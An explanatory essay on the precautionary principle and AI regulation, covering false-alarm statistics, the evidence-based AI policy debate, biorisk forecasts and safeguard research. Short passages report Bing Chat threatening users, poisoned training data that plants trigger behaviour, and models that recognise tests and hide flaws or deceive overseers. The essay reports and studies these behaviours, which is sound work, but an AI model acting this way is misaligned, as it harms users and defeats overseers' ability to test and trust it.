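Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle and considers them truisms, useful mainly against people who demand certainty of harm before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans took this position, agreeing that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

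### Four premises

The argument for acting without proof has four premises:

1. The harm would be grave or irreversible.
2. There is a credible reason to expect it.
3. Proof would come too late to prevent it.
4. The cost of the measure is proportionate to the danger.

If all four are true, it is hard to defend waiting. But each of them can fail.

The first premise matters most when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can wait for the harm, learn from it and then undo it. However, precautions can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because a regulator delayed a good drug.

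The second premise excludes merely imagined dangers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher David Resnik's proposal to require scientific arguments for a threat, such as an analogy with a known hazard. The threat does not need a precedent. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives the example of Mount St Helens, where geologists expected an eruption although the volcano had been quiet for more than a century. But those geologists had seen other volcanoes erupt and knew the warning signs. People who predict that an AI system will escape human control have no earlier cases of that size for comparison.

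Probability still matters once a grave harm is plausible, though some defenders of precaution argue that it hardly does. A 1 in 100 chance of 100,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same disaster might both be plausible, but the first amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and the second to one. At the US government's figure of $14.2 million per life, eliminating the first risk is worth up to $14.2 billion, and eliminating the second is worth up to $14.2 million.

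The third premise was true of asbestos. By the time researchers established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The premise is weaker for harms that start small. If an AI agent occasionally deletes the wrong file, its developer can learn from the first few cases. Partial evidence, such as the results of experiments with novices, may also be available long before proof is. So the third premise usually supports acting on incomplete evidence, but seldom on no evidence at all.

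As for the fourth premise, the cost has to include any benefits people give up and any new dangers the precaution creates.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Scientists usually try hard not to announce an effect that does not exist, even if they miss some real effects as a result. Many defenders of precaution want regulators to accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer real harms, because a regulator who wrongly believes a substance is safe may let it kill people.

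How far to lean depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let F be the loss from a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and M the net loss from going without one that was needed. If r is the probability that the danger is real, acting is better than not acting when

r × M > (1 − r) × F

r > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of harm reaches 1/20, or 5%. By the same formula, someone who insists on being 95% sure before acting is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger.

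*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes a case where the formula can be applied. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19, and experts believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

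The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, or $1.95 billion. F is then $135 million and M is $1.815 billion, so vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Lawsuits and compensation brought the total cost to roughly $225 million, which would raise the threshold to about 12%, not counting the people the vaccine injured or killed. Hansen and Tickner class the episode as a false alarm but do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew.

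One of the government's advisers suggested a third option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. They had reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. But storing the vaccine would have avoided nearly all the harm the programme did.

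### When precautions carry risks of their own

Sunstein makes a more basic objection to the strong form of the principle, which he takes to require regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Vaccinating 40 million people created a risk, and leaving them unvaccinated would have created one too. A rule against taking unproven risks forbids both, so on his view the strong principle "leads in no direction at all".

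Sunstein uses findings from psychology to explain why the precautionary principle can still seem to give clear guidance. People mind losses more than missed gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and tend to assume that nature is benign. They therefore notice the danger of a new technology but overlook the danger of going without it.

The regulation of cured meat shows how such a conflict can arise and how regulators can sometimes resolve it. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites, which react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute could do everything they did. People would have been at risk with or without a ban. The government instead lowered the permitted amount and required meat processors to add vitamin C or a similar compound,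 which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about twenty years, the average amount of nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths.

Critics of Sunstein reply that few people hold the precautionary principle in the form he attacks. They say most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends even a strong version. He argues that putting the burden of proof on companies makes them study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, but does not require them to eliminate all risk.

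The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), avoids the paralysis by restricting when the principle applies. He starts from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule is too cautious. Suppose one option will yield 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a likely large gain to avoid a small loss. Gardiner would therefore use it only if four conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

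- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Installing a $50 million filter on the biology model could meet these conditions. The probability of an attack is very uncertain, and the worst result is tolerable with the filter but not without it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would probably fail the second condition, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and other benefits they would lose. If every option has an unacceptable worst case, the principle cannot guide the choice, which is better than forbidding every option. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply, disputes that these conditions capture what people mean by precaution, and argues that the varied safety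 practices of navigation capture it better.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel presents a version of the precautionary principle with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Two requirements limit how people may set these parts. Consistency means that the chosen version must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

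If a harm only has to be conceivable, the principle supports the filter, because somebody could conceivably use the model to make a weapon. But it also forbids the filter, because blocking a vaccine researcher could conceivably let a pandemic spread. This version is inconsistent, so Steel would require stronger evidence. If the principle instead requires tests showing that the model gives novices substantial help, and there is no comparable evidence that the filter would cause a pandemic, the principle is consistent and supports the filter.

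Steel thus turns Sunstein's objection into a test that a good version of the precautionary principle has to pass. Together with Gardiner's conditions, this test shows that such a principle can guide decisions. But people still have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and which evidence is good enough, and those are usually the questions they disagreed about in the first place.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

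Critics often warn that precaution leads to rules against dangers that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner gives the results in more detail. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the suspected risk had actually been regulated and later evidence showed with high confidence that it was absent.

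| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to humans. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although the treatment kills bacteria and the food is safe to eat. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the disease to destroy much of the crop again, but the disease did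 far less damage than the year before.

The cases came largely from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so the review is a good test of the examples those critics chose to publicise. Most did not support their argument, and only 4 were clearly false alarms, so the critics need better evidence.

But the review cannot show how often precaution goes wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to sample precautionary rules and find what share were unnecessary. The 88 cases leave out needless rules that no critic wrote about and useful products that companies abandoned because they expected a ban. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their method does not support that comparison, because the agency's examples of missed dangers were not a random sample either.

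The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Proving that something is harmless is so difficult that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the suspected risk, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight, and the 32 unsettled cases may include many more. Even when the risk is real, a rule against it can cost far more than it is worth.

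Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers called some risks real without evidence of harm, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as causes. If so, some of the 28 risks they classed as real belong in the unsettled group. The researchers also did not count the MMR vaccine scare as a false alarm, because regulators never restricted the vaccine. But a false alarm can do harm without any regulation, as this one did when frightened parents stopped vaccinating their children.

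A regulator that raises very few false alarms may be waiting too long to act. If missing a danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, regulators should act whenever the chance that a danger is real exceeds 5%, and they will often turn out to have acted needlessly. Hansen and Tickner suggest waiting too long as one explanation for their result.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, other products depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

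The first half of the dilemma is an argument against detailed early rules, because a commission that believed dust was the main danger would have regulated dust. The second half is an argument against waiting. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021. Society regained control, but the delay exposed generations of children to lead.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. This is good advice where it is possible, but nobody can recall an open-weight AI model once people have downloaded it. The case for early precaution is therefore stronger for such models, even if there is no more evidence of danger.

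### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and wrote that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Some members of Congress had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

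*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that such a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks, because some harms are harder to measure than others, some have no precedent, and companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper also points out that *Challenger* had completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since they are reasonably compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

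They argue from history that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the climate sceptic Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science was too uncertain for drastic action. They print both next to a passage from the congressional letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which.

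The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but it does not show that the letter was wrong. The tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed. By 1965 that evidence was strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. Climate change is a closer parallel, because in 1990 scientists could predict warming from well-understood physics but had not yet clearly detected it, but no equally reliable theory predicts what advanced AI systems will do. A fair comparison would also include people who asked for more evidence and turned out to be right. In 1977, for example, a defender of saccharin could have used much the same words as the tobacco doctor.

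Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about what to do next. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second, because process rules produce evidence. Their 15 goals for regulators are all of this type. For example, developers would have to:

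- register their most advanced models with the government;
- have outside experts assess the risks;
- report serious incidents promptly;
- document how they would shut a model down.

Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

Without such rules, companies may have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a design fault in an email, because the other side could use it in a lawsuit. Sachs similarly argues that a company gains little by investigating its product if the product is legal until someone proves it harmful. The amount of evidence available therefore depends partly on who has the burden of proof.

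Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering a few models by mistake practically negligible. That may be right for registration, but fifteen requirements together could strain a small developer. Reports can also be misleading because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Center for AI Policy argues that reporting rules would be worthwhile even if current safety tests were useless. This is true of reports on security spending or incidents, but a compulsory report on a useless test would mostly create false confidence.

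The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty, and wanted policy to help produce evidence faster. They still put more weight on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also warned against relying too heavily on the computing power used in training to decide which models to regulate. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power as the best measure available for now.

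People can also reduce the disagreement by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger action. The news outlet Transformer describes these as if-then commitments, which require certain protections if a model has a certain dangerous ability. People who expect the ability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can agree on such a commitment. But somebody still has to test for the ability, and the tests may be inconclusive. Some companies strengthened protections because they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. A commitment that required proof of the ability would have let them delay those protections.

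### Relying on general law

Others would rather have no special rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that existing negligence, fraud and contract law can deal with most of the harm from new technology. Legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, so early rules may lock in an immature design. Such rules also tend to favour large companies, which can afford to comply and have the most influence over the drafting. The article traces a pattern of wonder, fear and regulation back to the printing press.

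*Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) discusses an old rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of a car. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars when it disappeared. Howell adds that researchers counted only 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how much people used the technology. But that count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, and a low total is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

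These are good reasons to be wary of detailed early rules, but weaker reasons to rely on lawsuits, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose the developer of the biology model is worth $20 billion. An attack would do $100 billion of damage, but the company could lose only $20 billion. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, a filter that prevents 60% of the harm saves the company at most $12 million a year in expected liability, compared with $60 million for society, so the company would not pay $50 million for it. Even the simpler filter, which prevents 40% of the harm and costs $15 million, would save the company only $8 million.

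Rules that gather information make sense even when forecasts are unreliable, because they help people find out what a technology will do. They would also help courts, since people who sue for negligence need documents that show what the company knew.

### Facts and burdens of proof

Two people can disagree about a precaution because they disagree about the facts or about who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose two officials both put the annual chance of an attack between 0.05% and 0.2%, a range that includes the full filter's break-even point of 0.083%. One follows the British rule for nuclear plants and puts the burden of proof on the company, while the other follows the American rule and puts it on the regulator. They can reach opposite decisions even though they agree on every fact.

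Both kinds of disagreement occur in the dispute over AI:

| Claim | Kind of disagreement | What would help to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models give novices real help with biological weapons | Factual | Trials with and without a model |
| Most early alarms about new technology are false | Factual | A sample of alarms chosen without regard to how they turned out |
| Nobody can usefully estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe | Factual | The track record of similar forecasts |
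| Regulators should have to show harm before restricting a model | Burden of proof | Comparing the costs of the two mistakes, and who bears them |
| Developers should have to show safety before releasing a model | Burden of proof | The same |

One way to tell them apart is to ask each person what result would change their mind. If neither official in the example would change their mind unless the estimate became much more precise, they should argue about what to do when it stays imprecise. That argument is partly about fairness. One reason to put more of the burden on the developer is that it receives much of the profit from a new model while strangers bear much of the risk. But patients and researchers who would benefit from the model have no say in how cautious the developer has to be.

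The amount of evidence required can also differ between measures. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. For the biology model, the simple filter repays its cost if the annual chance of an attack is above about 0.04%. If withholding the model altogether would cost its users and developer $2 billion a year, and a third of would-be attackers would switch to another model, withholding it would be worthwhile only if the chance was above 3%, or 80 times as high. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% can therefore consistently support the filter and oppose withholding the model.

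## How researchers estimate which AI safeguards will work

Car regulators can use crash records to estimate how well a safety measure works, but nobody has comparable records for attacks that AI made possible. Bengio and colleagues add that developers build and release models so quickly that safeguards are hard to test under realistic conditions. Researchers therefore estimate a safeguard's effect by asking people to forecast it, by calculating it from a model of how an attack would unfold, or by measuring it on AI systems with known faults.

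### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, has applied the first method to biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The researchers then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain protections.

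| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections | 0.4% |

Under the package of protections, developers would have to keep the weights of their leading models private and make it harder for users to get around the safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check their customers and orders.

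In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the package removes 0.85 points, so the package is about 89% effective. This figure is approximate because the median expert may be a different person for each question. Removing 0.85 points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $12 billion at the American government's value of a statistical life.

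No single company could install the whole package. A developer that protects only its own model gets just part of the benefit, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model. The forecasters also had to imagine how well the protections would work. If they assumed that companies would stop people from bypassing safeguards, the 89% is partly a result of that assumption.

Another difficulty is that a forecast about a world with a safeguard may reflect more than the safeguard's effects. Governments often pass safety laws after a disaster, so someone who imagines a world with compulsory DNA screening may also imagine that it has had a serious scare and become more careful in other ways. Telling forecasters to hold everything except the safeguard fixed would help, but they may find that hard to do.

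### A trial that tested the forecasters

It takes many years to check a forecast about a rare epidemic, but the forecast depends on smaller questions that an experiment can answer sooner, such as whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It assigned them at random to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted about the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

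| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, possibly because they had forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions in general.

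The trial was also small. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. A result of 5.2% is hard to reconcile with a true success rate of 27%, but it is compatible with any rate up to about 13%, so the AI models could have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. Newer models may help more.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI could answer questions about laboratory work, even though they overestimated how much it would help novices do that work. Most forecasters in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

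A later forecast casts doubt on the 1.5% in the first table. Experts had said the risk would rise to that level if AI passed the virologists' test, and AI had passed it. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel about an outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was 0.3%, even though their definition was broader and included any outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. Because the panels were different, the experts did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the gap suggests that people say they will react more strongly to a test score than they later do.

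Learning the trial's result changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change may be reasonable, since beginners' laboratory skill is only one of the things an attack requires. Before forecasters learned the result, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range is too wide to settle most break-even calculations.

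The survey was more useful for agreeing in advance on what future evidence would mean. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. A developer could decide now which safeguards it would add at that level of risk, then pay for the trial.

### What agreement among experts is worth

Surveys can cover many more measures and risks than a trial. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) was an early survey of which measures experts favour. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that experts considered a few measures the most effective against systemic risks, but advised policymakers to look for more evidence from real use.

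In a larger survey in late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon under two scenarios, one in which organisations carried on as they were and one in which they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". Without the mitigations, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, only five risks were above 10%, but all 24 were still above 5%.

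The drop from 18 risks to 5 is weaker evidence for the mitigations than it looks, because it depends on the cutoff for listing a risk. A risk that falls from 10.5% to 9.5% leaves the list even though it has hardly changed. The experts also judged the mitigations as one package, so the survey helps to decide which risks deserve attention but not which safeguard to adopt.

The experts' probabilities are hard to accept as stated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Even with mitigations, 24 independent risks at 5% each would give 71%. The risks overlap and share causes, so the experts' answers don't imply totals that high, but few people who considered the overall chance would put it anywhere near these figures.

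The definition of a catastrophe may be part of the explanation, because it included any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At $14.2 million per life, a million deaths are valued at $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the financial threshold. An expert who imagined an expensive cyberattack and one who imagined a pandemic could therefore give the same answer about very different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

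Adding more experts helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose each expert's estimate of a safeguard's effectiveness contains an error that all of them share, typically 10 percentage points, and a personal error of typically 20 points. The typical error in the average of n experts is then

√(10² + 20²/n)

The typical error of the average estimate is about 22 points for one expert, 11 for 25 experts and 10 for 272. Averaging cancels out the experts' personal errors but not the error they share, so a large panel can agree closely on an answer that is 10 points off.

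In the laboratory trial, the median forecast was too high in every group, so averaging the groups would not have corrected this shared error. The forecasts of an outbreak moved closer together in the second survey, but by then people had seen the trial's result and one another's answers, so some may only have been following the group.

Agreement among experts has some value in judging a safeguard. If experts who know the evidence disagree about whether the safeguard would work at all, nobody should be confident in it. Agreement based on experiments that each expert has checked is much better evidence than agreement based on the same few papers or the same intuition.

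### A safeguard as a changed probability

To build a risk model, people have to specify which step in an attack a safeguard would affect. Touzet and colleagues argue that the model needs both a scenario, which traces the path from a danger to the harm, and an estimate for each step. They criticize most public attempts to estimate AI risk for measuring only what an AI model can do. A high score on a biology test is one input, but the result has to be a probability of harm, which also depends on who would attempt an attack and what else might stop them.

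The calculation resembles the event trees that nuclear engineers use. Suppose two people a year seriously try to cause an epidemic. Without AI, 2% of such people have the necessary skill, and with an AI model that has no safeguards, 12% do. Of those with the skill, 5% obtain the materials and succeed. The annual chance of an epidemic is then about 2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2% without AI and 2 × 0.12 × 0.05 = 1.2% with the model.

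A filter that removes 80% of the model's help lowers the share with the skill from 12% to 4%. Screening DNA orders affects the last step, and here it cuts the 5% to 2.5%.

| Protection | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Filter | 0.4% |
| Screening | 0.6% |
| Both | 0.2% |

Alone, the filter removes 0.8 percentage points and screening removes 0.6, but together they remove only 1.0. If screening is already in place, adding the filter removes 0.4 points, half as much as it would alone. The package in the 2025 forecasting study has the same problem. Researchers cannot tell from its combined effect how much either part is worth, because that depends on whether the other part is already in place.

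The 80% figure for the filter may not apply to would-be attackers if it comes from a test of ordinary users. Suppose half of the people who could gain the skill from the model can also get around the filter. The filter then removes only half of the model's help, and the risk falls to 0.7% instead of 0.4%. Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates often neglect such links between steps.

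Such links also affect how uncertain the answer is. Suppose three steps could each be wrong by a factor of three. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 27 if one mistaken belief pushes all three in the same direction. Analysts can run the calculation thousands of times with different inputs to see the spread of results, but they still have to decide how closely the errors are linked.

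GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this approach using historical cases and expert judgment. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

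In this scenario, a safeguard that prevented 1% of the added harm would be worth $1 billion a year. Almost any safeguard that worked would therefore repay its cost if the scenario came true, so the disagreement is about whether it will. A rough calculation from the Active Site trial puts the effect of mid-2025 models on novices' success between a drop of 9 percentage points and a gain of 6. Those models probably could not have produced an increase of 10 points, although the trial used different people from those in the scenario and covered only some of the steps.

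Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI report, and their median estimates were similar to the report's. This is mildly reassuring, but they had just read the report's reasoning and could easily have shared its mistakes. The model's main advantage is that a critic can point to a particular step, such as the 10 points, and propose an experiment to measure it.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare the results of such models with a limit set in advance. A safeguard would then matter most when it brought a system below the limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the filter in the example would make release acceptable, while screening alone would not. Because the result could depend on one disputed input, they want independent experts to check the developers' models.

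### Experiments on models with known faults

Researchers can also test a safeguard directly by training an AI model to have a particular flaw, then checking whether the safeguard detects or removes it. Because they created the flaw, they know whether the safeguard has succeeded. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

These experiments have produced some surprising failures. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In other work, 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave when it received a certain prompt. Researchers can now test safeguards against either problem on models like these.

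AI agents could do much of this testing. For example, a developer could give them a small model that flatters its users and a score for how often it does so. The agents might then try hundreds of methods, the best of which removes most of the flattery.

Such a result would be stronger evidence than a survey, because it would measure what the method did. But the agents could succeed only if someone had already defined the failure and found a way to score it, and developers worry most about failures they haven't noticed or can't measure. When agents try many methods against the same score, the winning method may also improve the score more than the behaviour, so it needs a new test.

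A method that works on a small model may work less well on a large one, and this can change which method is best. Suppose method A reduces a failure by 90% in a small model but has a 30% chance of working on the most capable models, while method B reduces it by 60% and has an 80% chance. If each method either works as well on the most capable models as on the small one or does nothing, A's expected reduction is 27% and B's is 48%, so B is the better choice even though A did better on the small model. Testing both on models of several sizes would give some evidence of this, especially if A's advantage shrank as the models grew.

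A planted flaw may also be easier to remove than one that developed by itself during training. A very capable model might recognise the test and hide the flaw, which a small model is less likely to do.

### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

Experiments take time and money, so somebody first has to decide which ideas to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined whether AI models can help with that decision. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

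The researchers' initial scores agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, including pairs of proposals that answered different questions. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

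The 77% therefore describes unusually clear cases. It would be a mistake to conclude that experienced researchers agree on three-quarters of all proposals.

Some of the disagreement came from haste. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was not enough time to form a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce misreadings, but it would help less with the most common cause of disagreement, which was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. This accounted for 23% of cases, and only an experiment could show who was right. Another 21% of the disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

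The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing. The 60% is less impressive because 19 models were tested, and the highest of 19 scores from random guessing would typically be about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did much worse on the other 18 pairs. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

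The lowest-scoring model's choices matched the researchers' on only about 41% of the pairs. With so few pairs, a score that low could be due to chance, or the model's choices could consistently favor something the researchers do not value.

TASTE scores a model by how often it agrees with researchers about which of two proposals is better. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can pick the ones that turn out to be useful. If the researchers are right about 70% of the pairs, a model that matched all their choices, including the mistakes, would score 100%, while a model that always picked the better proposal would score 70%.

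Nor does 77% agreement reveal how often the researchers are right. If two people each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 77% when a is about 87%. But if both have learned the same mistaken ideas about what makes good research, they could agree 77% of the time and be right no more than half the time. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs, including some that the researchers rejected, and compare the results. That would be expensive, but it would measure how often the judgments are right.

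A model that matched researchers' preferences could save them time by giving feedback on early drafts. But if it matched them only 60% of the time and strongly preferred whatever answered the question most directly, it could also steer them away from good ideas.

### Interpretability, a forecast under revision

Researchers sometimes have to forecast the value of a whole field, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. If interpretability worked well enough, developers could check whether a model was deceiving them even when its behaviour looked fine.

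Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Anthropic was increasing its work on the subject, with the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. A reply titled *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputed that the field was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its author had once believed that it was.

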